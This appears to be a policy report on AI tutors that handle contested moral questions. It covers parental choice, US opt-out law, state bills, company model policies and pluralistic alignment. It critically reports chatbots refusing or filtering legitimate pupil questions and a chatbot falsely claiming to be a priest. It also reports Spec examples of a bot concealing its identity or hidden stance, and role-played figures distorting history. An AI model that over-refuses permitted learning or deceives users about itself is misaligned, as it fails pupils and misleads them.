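Even if a public body lists the moral questions that every tutor should treat as settled, someone has to decide how tutors handle the rest, and many parents think the decision is theirs. Acting on that belief used to be expensive, because a family that wanted a Catholic, Muslim or humanist education had to find a school with its own building and teachers, or teach the child at home. A software company can now write a different system prompt for each school or family at little extra cost, so two pupils in the same classroom could have tutors that teach different views on euthanasia.

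Parents could refuse an AI tutor, choose among several, or set the values of the one their school uses. American laws and court cases are mostly about refusing, while the philosophical arguments are mostly about choosing.

### The case for parental choice

In *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, Ebels-Duggan starts, like Rawls, from the idea that the state should be able to justify its use of power to all reasonable citizens. By "reasonable" she means people who value cooperating with those who disagree with them enough to sometimes give up a political victory for it. She calls this relationship civic friendship. To preserve it, the state must not rely on a justification that works only if some reasonable citizen's worldview is false.

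She thinks even a lesson on careers can break this rule. Most schools present careers as a matter of personal preference. A lesson that lists soldier alongside nurse and plumber teaches a child of pacifists that joining the army is one acceptable option among many, which her parents believe is false. Deciding which questions are matters of preference is itself a moral decision. Young children also struggle to tell a teacher who treats several views equally from one who thinks they are equally good.

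Ebels-Duggan argues that reasonable citizens could all accept letting parents choose the worldview their children are taught, within limits, but could not all accept letting the state choose it. Vouchers, home schooling, charter schools or individual exemptions could allow children to learn their parents' worldview as true and also learn about its rivals. She does not recommend any of these in particular.

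One objection is that children taught this way will look down on outsiders. She replies that political liberalism already assumes people can respect fellow citizens whose beliefs they think are wrong. A teacher who openly holds a faith can show pupils how to do this by making the best case for a view they know the teacher rejects. An AI tutor could make the same case, but it would be a weaker example because pupils have little reason to think it believes anything.

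Her argument covers only reasonable parents, but a school system also has to deal with unreasonable ones. Some parents would want a tutor that never mentions rival beliefs or mentions them only with contempt. In an ordinary school, classmates and library books make it difficult to isolate a child from other views, but a filtered tutor could almost completely isolate a child who studies mostly with it. Her argument therefore supports parental choice only if every version of the tutor has to describe other views accurately and respectfully.

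Galston also defends parents, but because he thinks a state that promotes self-examination puts pressure on communities that live by tradition or obedience. In "Two Concepts of Liberalism" (1995), he therefore prefers a liberalism that protects diversity to one that promotes autonomy. He traces the first kind to Europe's attempts to live with religious division after the Reformation.

He also limits those communities by arguing, in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), that people must be able to leave. To do so, they need to know about other ways of life, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing, and have the skills to live elsewhere. A tutor for a strict religious community could teach its faith as true without pressing a girl to question it. But it would have to teach her enough mathematics and English to find work outside, and answer truthfully if she asked whether the law allows her to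 leave. These conditions bring back a good deal of autonomy, so Galston is closer to Brighouse than his preference for diversity suggests.

### Clayton's case against parents

The British philosopher Matthew Clayton, in *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), turns the usual objection to state indoctrination against parents:

1. The state may not direct people's lives by a comprehensive doctrine they could reasonably reject, because its power is coercive, they did not choose to live under it, and it affects them deeply.
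2. Parents' power over their children is also coercive, unchosen and profound in its effects.
3. Parents therefore may not enrol their children in a comprehensive doctrine either.

Clayton's view rules out both baptising a child and raising her as an atheist. He does want parents to teach justice, which includes treating other people as free and equal, because everyone owes that to everyone else. On his view, the family's version of an AI tutor should convey much the same values as the state's version, and neither should steer the child towards a religion.

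Parents can reply that their relationship with a child is unlike a government's. A mother who takes her son to Mass is sharing something she loves with him, and family life would be poorer if she had to hide it. Brighouse and the political theorist Adam Swift argue similarly in *Family Values* (2014) that parents may share their enthusiasms with their children as part of a close relationship, but they don't think this gives parents a general right to shape their children's values.

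This reply is a better defence of going to Mass together than of using a Catholic tutor, because software that presents arguments for the faith during a chemistry lesson does not bring mother and son closer. Clayton's argument is therefore stronger against parents who configure an AI tutor than against parents who practise a religion at home, though it still depends on the controversial premise that parental authority needs the same justification as political authority.

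Another worry is that children with separate tutors would stop learning together. Bellwether (2025), an American education nonprofit, describes public schools as places where many pupils meet ideas unlike their own. Suppose the pupils in a class prepare for a debate on the Crusades, each with a Catholic, Muslim or secular tutor. The debate might be better than usual, because pupils would hear opposing views from people who hold them. But it would fail if the tutors had taught them different facts about who attacked whom. So the damage depends on whether the tutors teach the same core facts, and on how much of the school day pupils still spend together.

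### What American courts have decided

Parents in the United States have fought over these questions mainly under the First Amendment's protection of religious exercise. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), three Amish fathers refused to send their children to school after eighth grade, although Wisconsin required attendance until sixteen. The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. It found that high school would take adolescents away from their community during formative years, press them to conform to outside values, and substantially interfere with their religious development. It added that probably few other religious groups could make such a convincing case.

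In *Mozert v. Hawkins* (1987), the dispute over Tennessee's reading books, a federal appeals court ruled against the parents. It reasoned that the school had required children to read and discuss the stories, but not to affirm or deny any belief or do anything their religion forbade. According to Brookings' *Legal experts weigh in on the implications of the 2025 Supreme Court*, federal courts often rejected similar challenges on the ground that parents could still teach their own view at home.

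The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) made such challenges much easier to win. Montgomery County, Maryland, had introduced five storybooks with gay and transgender characters for children from kindergarten to fifth grade. The school board at first notified parents in advance and let them withdraw their children, then ended both practices, partly because the number of requests was growing. Parents of several faiths sued. The Court voted six to three to grant them a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side while a case continues.

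The majority held that the lessons posed "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs parents wished to pass on, because the books presented same-sex weddings as something to celebrate and the board had given teachers replies that reinforced the message. If a child said that someone born a girl can't be a boy, the board suggested that teachers reply that the comment was hurtful. The Court said that the board's description of the lessons as mere exposure to ideas did not settle whether they interfered with a child's religious development.

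That finding triggered strict scrutiny, which requires a government to show that its policy serves an interest of the highest order and is narrowly tailored to it. The board said opt-outs disrupted classes and stigmatised some pupils. The Court was unconvinced because the board still allowed opt-outs for other reasons. It also rejected the suggestion that unhappy parents could pay for private school or teach their beliefs after hours.

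*Mahmoud* lets parents remove their own children from some lessons but does not give them a veto over the curriculum. Because it rests on religion, a secular parent who dislikes a tutor's politics gains little from it. The Court also said judges should consider the children's ages and whether a lesson is neutral or hostile towards religion. A tutor that gave sixteen-year-olds the arguments for and against same-sex marriage would therefore be much easier to defend than the Maryland storybooks.

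The county later agreed to pay $1.5 million and accept court-enforced rules on notice and opt-outs, as JNS's *Maryland school district to pay $1.5 million* reports. In the first few months after the ruling, only 43 families in a district of almost 160,000 pupils asked to opt out.

### Why conversations are harder to opt out of

No court appears to have applied *Mahmoud* to an AI tool yet. The closest cases concern technology in general. In August 2026, seven Pennsylvania families sued the Lower Merion school district for the right to refuse school laptops and tablets. They state in their complaint that the case "is not about curriculum" (quoted in Walsh, 2026, *These Parents Want to Opt Their Kids Out of Ed Tech*), and they rely on a general right of parents to direct their children's upbringing. Two lawyers Walsh interviewed, one of them sympathetic, thought the claim went further than the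 Supreme Court has so far.

On 1 December 2026, parents from eight states sued Google in Texas to have its Gemini chatbot removed from its education products. They say the company essentially forces pupils to use the chatbot (Mion, 2026, *Parents file lawsuit seeking to block Google's AI tools in school systems*). Winning either case would help parents refuse an AI tool but would not let them choose its values.

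We can therefore only infer how *Mahmoud* would apply to a tutor. Opt-outs have so far depended on knowing the material in advance. Religion Clause's *Lower Court Applies Supreme Court's Classroom Religious Opt-Out Decision* (2025) reports that a father identified ten books, and a Massachusetts judge applying the ruling ordered the school to make reasonable efforts to keep his five-year-old son away from them. A tutor produces its answer only after the pupil asks, so nobody can list it or send it home beforehand. Even for ordinary lessons, NEA (2025), the largest American teachers' union, says the decision leaves unclear how much notice schools must give parents.

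A school could block topics for particular pupils instead, but this is crude. Blocking the topic of same-sex marriage might stop a sixteen-year-old from getting an explanation of the 2015 Supreme Court decision that legalised it. It might also let through a fractions exercise in which a boy's two fathers share a pizza.

It is also unclear whether a tutor's private answer counts as required instruction. The Maryland lessons were compulsory, while a pupil who asks a tutor about gender has raised the subject herself. A district could argue that it never required her to hear the answer, and her parents could reply that the district required her to use the tutor and that a seven-year-old's curiosity is not consent.

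Some features of AI tutors would help parents in court. The judges in *Mahmoud* ruled without waiting to see what happened in classrooms, because the board's written instructions showed what teachers would say. A system prompt with instructions for answering questions about gender could be the same kind of evidence. Chat records could show what a tutor told a child, whereas parents can rarely prove what a teacher said. And if a school can change one pupil's settings without sending anyone out of the room, it will have a harder time claiming that accommodating her would disrupt the class.

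### Proposals for giving parents control

The Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026) lets parents withdraw a child from AI tools designed for pupils at any time, without academic penalty. Each year, districts must tell parents which tools they use, who supplies them, what data the tools collect and what they are for. Districts do not have to say what values a tool conveys, so a parent could learn that the school uses a certain tutor for history without learning how it discusses the Crusades. The act also requires an employee to review AI output before the school uses it in instruction or feedback, which is hard to reconcile with a live conversation between a tutor and a pupil.

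Other proposals would require schools to get parents' permission first. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) counted 71 state bills on AI in classroom teaching by June, 11 of which had become law. A South Carolina bill would require written consent and let parents sue. Jones explains in *AI is the Latest Threat to Parental Rights in Education* why many parents want such a rule. Federal guidance lets companies treat a school's approval as the parents' consent to collecting a young child's data. When Jones declined to let her children use school devices, the district told her parents could not opt out.

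Consent rules protect parents who object to AI altogether, but they do little for a parent who wants an AI tutor to teach algebra without conveying views on abortion. Some campaigners would rule out even a tutor that follows the family's values. Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' group, has published a sample speech that includes the line "No platform should shape a child's worldview", as quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *You Can’t Stop AI In Schools*. If every tutor conveys some values, no supplier can meet that demand. The group also wants to ban systems that profile pupils by religious or political values, and a tutor set to a family's religion would have to store something very like such a profile.

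*Parental Rights in the Age of AI Education*, a memo from the conservative Claremont Institute's magazine The American Mind, would give parents more real choice. It recommends asking every widely used school model the same questions each year and publishing the answers. The questions would test for ideological content, political bias and infringements of parental rights, and families could then choose schools whose tools match their values. Parents could also get copies of their children's chats, withhold the chats from the school, and delete the personal data a model has stored.

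The memo justifies this partly by claiming that most language models lean left because they learned from the web. The training data that Ceron and colleagues examined fits that claim. The memo infers that most AI tutors lean left too, but post-training and system prompts can change a model's answers considerably, so someone would have to test the tutors themselves. The memo also claims that OpenAI and Google deliberately steered their models away from facts that contradict liberal views on race and gender. Testing the models' answers can reveal a slant, but it can't show whether the companies intended it.

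The case for public testing does not depend on these claims, since a progressive parent whose district buys a conservative tutor would also want to see the results. The memo's sample questions, such as how many genders there are, reflect conservative parents' concerns, so whoever ran the test would need to collect questions from other parents as well. ExcelinEd's *Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026), a model law from an education policy group, already includes bias testing in its definition of an impact assessment. Publishing the tutor's answers would be more useful to parents than a certificate saying that it had passed.

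### Tutors that teach a faith

The American Mind predicts that some companies will build religious models for schools. The best-known religious systems so far serve the general public rather than tutor pupils, but they give some idea of the difficulties. Magisterium AI, which the technology company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers questions about Catholicism using a collection of church documents. Its makers emphasise that it cites those documents, so users can check its answers against official teaching.

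A chatbot made by a religious organisation can still make mistakes about that religion. In 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends the Catholic faith, launched a chatbot called Father Justin, which appeared as an animated priest. Users reported that it claimed to be a real priest and said that a baby could be baptised in Gatorade, a sports drink. Catholic Answers removed the priestly character within days. Catholic adults spotted the mistakes quickly, but a nine-year-old learning the catechism might not.

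Citations help most where a religion has official documents and a recognised authority to interpret them. Sunni Islam, Judaism and many Protestant churches have no single authority, so a tutor's maker has to decide whose interpretation to follow. A family that picks "the Muslim tutor" could get one that follows a different school of Islamic law from their mosque. On subjects the maker never thought about, the tutor will probably fall back on the underlying model's values, so parents may have chosen less of its worldview than they believe.

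### When should the pupil decide?

Ebels-Duggan accepts that the state must justify an education to the child as well as to the parents, but points out that a young child has no settled worldview to appeal to. She also denies that teaching one worldview as true violates autonomy. If autonomy means being able to think carefully about one's values, a faith tutor can develop it. If it means being able to imagine giving up any value, she doubts it is worth having, since a good education should make racism unthinkable.

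Her argument shows that people may safely hold some convictions beyond revision, but not that parents should choose which ones. Rejecting racism protects other people, whereas a fixed belief about which church is true mainly affects the believer's own life. A child who comes to doubt that belief has a strong claim to look into it. Feinberg's idea of an open future also supports this claim.

Justice William Douglas raised this problem in *Yoder*. He thought the Court had considered only the parents' wishes, when the children might want to be pianists, astronauts or oceanographers. He agreed with the ruling for Frieda Yoder, one of the three teenagers, because she had testified that her own religious beliefs led her to oppose going to high school. He dissented about the other two because nobody had asked for their views.

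Some countries already transfer such choices from parents to children in stages. Under a German law of 1921, parents decide a young child's religion, but from twelve they cannot change it against the child's will, and from fourteen the child decides. In England, parents can withdraw a child from sex education at secondary school, but the child can choose to attend from three terms before turning sixteen.

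A similar scheme could work for AI tutors. Parents would choose the worldview for a young child, a twelve-year-old could refuse a change, and a fourteen-year-old could switch to a different one. The exact ages are debatable, since children mature at different rates, but applying fixed ages is easier than asking a school to judge each pupil's maturity.

The right to switch would mean little if parents could read every conversation, as The American Mind proposes. A fifteen-year-old who doubts their family's religion or thinks they may be gay would learn not to ask about it. Parents of a six-year-old have good reason to see the full record. For a teenager, a school could show parents the tutor's settings, its public test results and the subjects studied, but keep the conversations private. Trained staff could step in when a record suggests that the child is in danger, including at home.

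## What do existing AI tutors do when a pupil raises a contested question?

A parent who wants to choose an AI tutor by its values will struggle to find out what those values are. The companies that make the main products publish a lot about safety, such as how a model should respond to talk of self-harm, but most say much less about how it should answer a pupil who asks about abortion or the monarchy. A tutor may decline such questions, answer only from approved course material, present several views, ask guiding questions, speak as a historical figure, or follow a stance that the school has set. Many products combine several of these approaches.

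### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. If someone asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". If someone asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, it should clearly state that these are wrong, because they violate fundamental human rights.

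OpenAI sorts moral questions into open and settled ones, as many philosophers of education do, but it gives examples instead of a test for telling them apart. The death penalty could count as either, since many human rights groups call it a violation while the United States and Japan still use it. OpenAI says that if it trained models to obey instructions only when they fitted the company's idea of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But it still has to make some moral judgments to treat slavery as a settled question and euthanasia as an open one.

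OpenAI's extra rules for teenagers concern safety. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: put teenagers' safety first, encourage support from people offline, treat teens like teens, and be transparent. The model should take extra care with subjects such as suicide, sexual roleplay, drugs and eating disorders. The rest of the Spec applies equally to teenagers and adults, so a thirteen-year-old who asks about euthanasia should get the same neutral treatment as an adult.

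ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17, follows the same pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes study tools, parental controls and new safety tests, but does not mention moral, political or religious questions. OpenAI updated the Spec on the same day, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention changes on relationships with teenagers and on false premises, but none on contested topics.

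Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, runs on OpenAI's models. In its account of responsible AI development, Khan Academy warns that the tutor can make factual errors or produce harmful content, and says it uses extra training, careful prompts, moderation and limits on daily use to reduce the risk. The account does not include a policy on contested values.

Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, discussed contested questions in an interview, Amanpour and Company's *Personalized AI Tutors?* (2023). Asked how an AI tutor would handle fights on American school boards over race, history and gender, he said that 90 to 95% of Americans hold reasonably consistent views on many of these issues. He said that people could show Khan Academy any answer they thought was biased, and it would adjust the tutor if it agreed. He added that a sceptical judge and a civil rights leader had both approved of Khan Academy's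 content on American history and government.

The reviewers had examined lessons made by people, not a chatbot's changing answers. Under Khan's approach, the company judges complaints about its own product, but he did give critics a way to complain, which some suppliers do not offer.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares Claude's role on contested questions to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and not volunteer opinions on the most heated ones, but should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Businesses that build on Claude can change these defaults. In the learning mode of Claude for Education, a product Anthropic launched for universities in 2025, Claude asks students how they would approach a problem before helping them solve it, but this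 teaching method doesn't settle which views Claude should treat as reasonable.

None of the five principles behind LearnLM, the models Google designed for teaching, covers disputed values. The principles are to encourage active learning, manage the load on a learner's attention, adapt to the learner, stimulate curiosity, and help learners reflect on their own thinking.

Microsoft's recent commitments to schools are about safety and privacy. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that the company published guidance for parents in December 2026 on how schools use its AI tools and what controls teachers have. It had already agreed in September to ten contract principles written by the American Federation of Teachers, a large union. These forbid training AI on pupils' data, ban companion chatbots designed to create emotional attachment, and require notice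 of a data breach within 72 hours. Anthropic has since adopted them.

About two dozen districts have shown interest in adding the terms to their Microsoft contracts. A district that adds them could end the contract or seek damages if the company misused a child's data. None of the terms Keierleber describes would help the district if the tutor favoured one political party.

### Declining to answer

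Refusing a whole category of questions is the easiest policy to explain to an angry parent. In 2024, Google had its Gemini chatbot decline questions about elections and political figures and suggest a web search. A company can train a model to refuse, use the system prompt to tell it to refuse, or put a separate filter between the model and the pupil.

OpenAI argues in its Model Spec that a model should not avoid a topic just because it is controversial, since refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Its example is the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square. A reply violates the Spec if it changes the subject, or if it describes the square's monuments without mentioning the killings. The reply about monuments is worse for a pupil, who may not realise that the tutor has left anything out.

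But OpenAI gives this rule the lowest level of authority in the Spec, so context alone can override it. A school that sets up an algebra tutor could in effect switch the rule off without mentioning politics.

Filters can also make a pupil regret asking a question. Khan Academy's *What are the Community Guidelines for Khanmigo?* tells pupils to keep to educational topics and forbids requests for violent, hateful or illegal content. If the system flags a child's message, it emails a teacher or parent, and a child who breaks the rules can lose access. But the history syllabus also covers violence and hatred. If a filter flagged a serious question about a lynching, the pupil could reasonably conclude that she should not have asked it.

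OpenAI describes narrower alerts for the parents of teenagers who use ChatGPT. In a July 2026 update, it said it did not intend the alerts to apply to political discussion or abstract questions. This lets pupils talk more openly about politics, provided the system can tell an abstract question from a plan.

A refusal does less harm if the tutor tells the pupil the question is a good one and names someone who can discuss it. OpenAI's teen principles recommend turning to trusted adults when a conversation becomes risky, but none of the companies discussed here has announced a general rule for sending moral questions to a teacher. Such a rule would depend on a teacher having time to answer.

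### Answering only from approved material

*An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (Happe, Fuchß and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor for German pupils aged 14 to 16 who are learning to program. The researchers used a general OpenAI model without retraining it. They uploaded the course as files divided into labelled sections, such as tasks, hints, explanations and common misconceptions. When a pupil asks a question, the system searches the files and gives the model the relevant passages, a method called retrieval. In the system prompt, the researchers instructed the model to use only that material, to answer only questions about the course, and never to give away the solutions.

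A teacher can inspect the files, so this design is easier to check than a model's training. But approved material also conveys values. The programming course is called "Rettet die Bienen!" (Save the Bees!), and pupils in the wider project build websites to raise awareness of dying bee colonies. Few parents would object to that, but if a pupil asked whether a pesticide ban would be fair to farmers, the tutor would probably treat her question as off topic, even though the subject came up in the course.

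Happe and colleagues write that the design eliminates hallucinations, false statements that language models sometimes make up. Their pilot could not show this, because it asked 13 students and teachers how useful and easy to use they found the tutor. Telling a model to use only certain files does not remove what it has already learned.

AI tutors can also stop following instructions as a conversation goes on. Weldon, in *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens*, quotes an eleventh-grader who found that in long conversations ChatGPT seemed to stop teaching her the way she had asked. She gave her instructions as a user, so a tutor might follow a school's system prompt for longer. A school should still test replies late in a long conversation as well as early ones.

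In the 2023 interview, Khan recalled a student who had watched a video on how the Senate confirms judges and officials, and asked Khanmigo why it mattered now. The tutor brought up recent hearings and the case of Merrick Garland, whose nomination to the Supreme Court a Republican Senate refused to consider in 2016. The student said this brought the subject to life. It was a good answer, but it quickly took her beyond the lesson, from a constitutional procedure to a partisan grievance. A fair tutor would need examples in which each party looks bad.

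### Presenting several views

OpenAI wants its models to give balanced answers by default and tries to achieve this mainly through post-training. In its Model Spec, OpenAI says a model should give the strongest arguments for each significant position and divide its attention according to how widely people accept each one and how well the evidence supports it. In the Spec's example on taxing the wealthy, the reply covers revenue for public services and fairness, then the risk that investors will leave.

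These two standards can conflict, since many people may accept a claim that the evidence contradicts. On moral questions, which evidence seldom settles, the model may rely mostly on how widely a view is accepted. It then matters whose opinions count, because a summary of views on homosexuality would look very different depending on whether the model weighted opinion in Sweden, in Nigeria or across the world.

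Some examples in OpenAI's Model Spec contain judgements a school might not share. If a user asks whether it is acceptable to celebrate Independence Day, the approved reply is an enthusiastic yes that calls the day "a meaningful way to honor history". The Spec classes a reply about marginalised groups and unfinished ideals as a violation because it implies one correct way to celebrate. That is reasonable for an adult who wants reassurance, but a pupil in a history class ought to consider some of what the rejected reply contains, and the approved reply is hardly neutral about the nation.

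A balanced answer can also leave a pupil thinking that moral questions have no better or worse answers. In another of the Spec's examples, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin. An adult will see the joke, but a child could learn that choosing a side is arbitrary, which is what a relativist tutor would teach her. The tutor would do better to ask which argument she found strongest and then test that argument.

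The Spec does warn against false neutrality. For example, the model should simply say yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Cases are harder when a pupil cannot tell whether the balance is false. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, worry about answers that look great but are only partly right. Their example is an OpenAI demonstration of the gas law whose sliders did not affect one another as the law requires. A fourteen-year-old would find it at least as hard to notice that a summary of three positions on euthanasia had misstated the third.

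### Asking guiding questions

Most companies that sell AI for learning now offer a mode in which the tutor asks questions instead of giving answers. ChatGPT's version is called Study Mode, and parents can turn it on by default. Companies can produce this behaviour with a system prompt alone, although they may also train models for it.

Khan said that for mathematics, Khanmigo also works out its own approach to the problem before replying, hides this from the pupil and compares it with what she wrote. If the two differ, the tutor asks her to explain her reasoning. This works well for algebra, because the hidden answer is usually right and the pupil can check it. If a tutor did the same with a question about euthanasia, it would compare her view with an opinion she never sees, and its questions could nudge her towards that opinion.

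Weldon also describes an Oklahoma principal who asked ChatGPT for Teens for a study guide to *Of Mice and Men*. It prompted her to think about how the characters relate to each other and what certain events mean. The novel ends with George shooting his friend Lennie to save him from a mob. Asking "What does this show about their friendship?" encourages a pupil to see the killing as an act of love, while asking "Did Lennie have any say in it?" encourages the pupil to doubt that reading. Neither question states a view, so a parent reading the record might not notice any steering.

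Questions also fail if pupils ignore them. Khan admits in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the first version of Khanmigo did not improve learning as much as many people had hoped. Pupils had to recognise that they needed help and know how to ask for it. The newer version is part of Khan Academy's exercises and prompts pupils to explain their answers. According to an interview in LA School Report, Khan Academy has also worked on the balance between giving help and asking questions.

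Torney and Radesky ask how easily a frustrated teenager could get the answer by switching modes or logging out. A pupil who did this with a moral question would get her opinion from an ordinary chatbot's defaults, whatever method the school chose.

### Speaking as a historical figure

Some products let pupils talk to a simulated historical figure. A system prompt specifies the character, and the model makes up the replies from what it learned in training. Khanmigo has offered dozens of characters, including Abigail Adams, Genghis Khan, Montezuma and Winston Churchill, according to 21Ninety. SchoolAI's *Harriet Tubman* simulates the American abolitionist who escaped from slavery and led others to freedom.

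In July 2023, The Washington Post published an "interview" with Khanmigo's version of Harriet Tubman. People of Color in Tech's *The Washington Post Published An Interview With AI Harriet Tubman* (2023) reports that many readers called it unethical and exploitative. Tubman could not write, so historians know her words mostly through other people, and a chatbot that speaks fluently as her suggests that we know far more about her than we do.

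Common Sense Media's *Khanmigo*, a review by an American nonprofit that rates media for children, calls such replies "speculations at best". The reviewers thought the replies could influence how young learners see these figures, even with frequent reminders that the conversation is a simulation. They also noted that pupils trust Khan Academy's lessons, so they are less likely to check what its chatbot tells them.

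The problem is worse when a model plays someone who did or suffered terrible things, because companies post-train their models to be pleasant and to avoid hateful language. A model playing a slave trader must either go against that training or make him kinder than he was.

In January 2025, the German historian Henrik Schönemann tested SchoolAI's Anne Frank character. When he asked who was responsible for her death, it avoided naming the Nazis and encouraged him to learn from the past instead of focusing on blame. Two years earlier, the phone app Historical Figures drew criticism because its simulated Nazi leaders expressed regret for their actions. The real Heinrich Himmler told SS officers in 1943 that the extermination of the Jews was a glorious page in their history, so an apologetic Himmler teaches pupils something false about how people commit mass murder and live with it.

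Khan Academy's *Using AI for Conversations* urges caution about these conversations, but it also suggests asking a figure which misconceptions about them they would like to correct. Asking this of an AI playing Genghis Khan invites a defence of his conquests, with no victim in the conversation to respond.

Literary characters are a safer choice than real people for a chatbot to play. Khan Academy offers both, and a pupil who doubts what the chatbot's Hamlet tells her can check the play. For real people, a tutor could quote letters, speeches and testimony, and say when the record doesn't answer a question.

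### Letting the school set the stance

In one example in the OpenAI Spec, a developer overrides the neutral default by telling the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the policy of favouring disadvantaged groups in admissions or hiring. When a user asks whether the model believes in the policy, the approved answer is a flat no with an argument against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

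The company says it gives developers this much freedom partly because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules on users to do worse in an open market. That reasoning fails in a school, where the district is the customer and pupils cannot switch.

OpenAI promises to keep its public version of ChatGPT objective, but that promise does not cover organisations that manage their own subscriptions. OpenAI encourages their administrators to follow the same principles but does not require it. It says anyone can use the public version for a transparent experience. A seventeen-year-old could compare the two versions at home, but ChatGPT for Teens starts at thirteen, so a ten-year-old is too young to do the same.

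OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. It does not explain how this applies to a ministry that has every tutor argue for the governing party's history of the country. The Spec also does not ensure that a tutor will admit to having a stance. In another example, a company wants to conceal which model its chatbot uses, and the approved reply has the chatbot pretend not to know. OpenAI warns that misleading people in this way may break its usage policies, but a pupil would have to suspect something before anyone could enforce those policies.

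Of these designs, only letting the school set the tutor's stance can deliver an endorsed framework, whether a single school writes the prompt or a ministry runs the whole platform, as in Singapore. The same design could equally deliver pluralistic value education if the tutor were prompted to present several views and question all of them. In both cases, the school could publish the prompt with almost no effort.

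### "Is it ever right to break the law?"

Suppose a 14-year-old types this question during a history lesson. The four replies below were invented for this report. The first follows an endorsed framework that includes respect for law and democracy.

> It is only very rarely right to break the law. In a democracy we choose the people who make our laws, and we all rely on each other to keep them. If you think a law is unfair, you can protest, write to your representative and, when you're older, vote. Some people, like Rosa Parks, broke unjust laws peacefully because they had no fair way to change them. We admire them for it, but they are the exception.

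The second is a refusal.

> That's an important question, but I can only help with your history course. Your teacher or another adult you trust would be a good person to ask. Shall we go back to the causes of the First World War?

The third is a balanced summary.

> Some people say you should always obey the law, because society depends on it. Socrates refused to escape from prison even though he thought the verdict was wrong. Martin Luther King argued that you may break an unjust law if you do it openly and accept the punishment. Others judge by the results, and would let a driver speed to get an injured child to hospital.

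The fourth uses guided questioning.

> Let's try two cases. A driver breaks the speed limit to get an injured child to hospital. A Black woman refuses to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, although the law requires her to. Did either of them do wrong? What would you say to someone who disagreed with you?

The endorsed reply gives the pupil a clear presumption in favour of obeying the law and reasons she can examine. It also assumes that she lives in a working democracy. A one-party state founded by revolutionaries could keep most of the wording but change the exception, so that its tutor honoured the founders' lawbreaking and condemned all other lawbreaking.

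She learns from the refusal that history and morality are separate subjects, even though the First World War raises moral questions. The tutor would also have to refuse when the class reached the suffragettes, whose campaign of window-breaking and arson is hard to understand without asking her question.

The balanced summary teaches her the most about what people have thought, but it makes the debate look neater than it is. It leaves out that Socrates also told his judges he would disobey an order to stop doing philosophy, and that some philosophers deny that anyone has a general duty to obey the law. It also treats "always obey" as an equally strong position, although anyone who holds that view must condemn the people who hid Jews from the Nazis. The arguments come close to settling that it is sometimes right to break the law, and a good summary would tell her that the open question is when.

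Guided questioning gives her the most practice in reasoning, but her conclusion depends heavily on which cases the tutor chooses. Almost every pupil will side with the driver and the woman on the bus, and may conclude that breaking the law is fine if you mean well. If the tutor had begun with a man who burns down an abortion clinic because he believes this will save lives, she would probably have leaned the other way. The tutor should use both kinds of case and then offer some of the arguments in the summary, since few fourteen-year-olds will come up with King's conditions on their own.

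The best reply could change with her next message. Suppose she writes, "My dad hits me. Is it wrong to take money from his wallet so I can leave?" A presumption in favour of the law would now be dangerous. Sending her to a trusted adult was the weakest response to her first question, but it is the most important part of the answer to this one. It has to be the right adult, though. Khanmigo's moderation system automatically alerts an adult connected to the child's account, and if she uses it at home, that could be her father.

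## Can a balanced tutor be specified and tested?

A contract can easily require an AI tutor to be "balanced", but it is hard to check whether the tutor meets that requirement. The summary of arguments about breaking the law and the guided questions on the same topic could both pass as balanced, though a pupil would learn different things from each. A school that wants an AI tutor to provide pluralistic value education has to tell the developer what to build, and it needs a test that a one-sided tutor would fail.

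### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) described three ways a language model can be pluralistic, and later researchers have largely kept its terms. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a perspective someone asks it to adopt. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

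Suppose 60% of a country's people oppose lowering the voting age to 16, 30% support it and 10% are unsure. If a pupil asks whether the voting age should be 16, an Overton-pluralistic tutor sets out the case on each side. A steerable tutor argues for the change if someone has told it to answer as a supporter. A distributional tutor says no about 60% of the time. Across a thousand pupils, its replies would match the spread of opinion in the country, but each pupil would hear only one opinion, usually the majority's.

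Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating surveys, a use Sorensen and colleagues suggest, but it suits a classroom badly. It also repeats common opinions more often than rare ones, even when the common opinion is harmful. A tutor can quote a poll to tell pupils what the public thinks.

Steerability is useful for debate practice, since a pupil who has to argue against votes at 16 needs a tutor that will argue for them. But it also lets a ministry set every tutor's stance, so a supplier could sell a model that is "pluralistic" in this sense to a government that wants pupils taught only one framework. Broad instructions, such as "answer as a Muslim would", also risk producing stereotypes.

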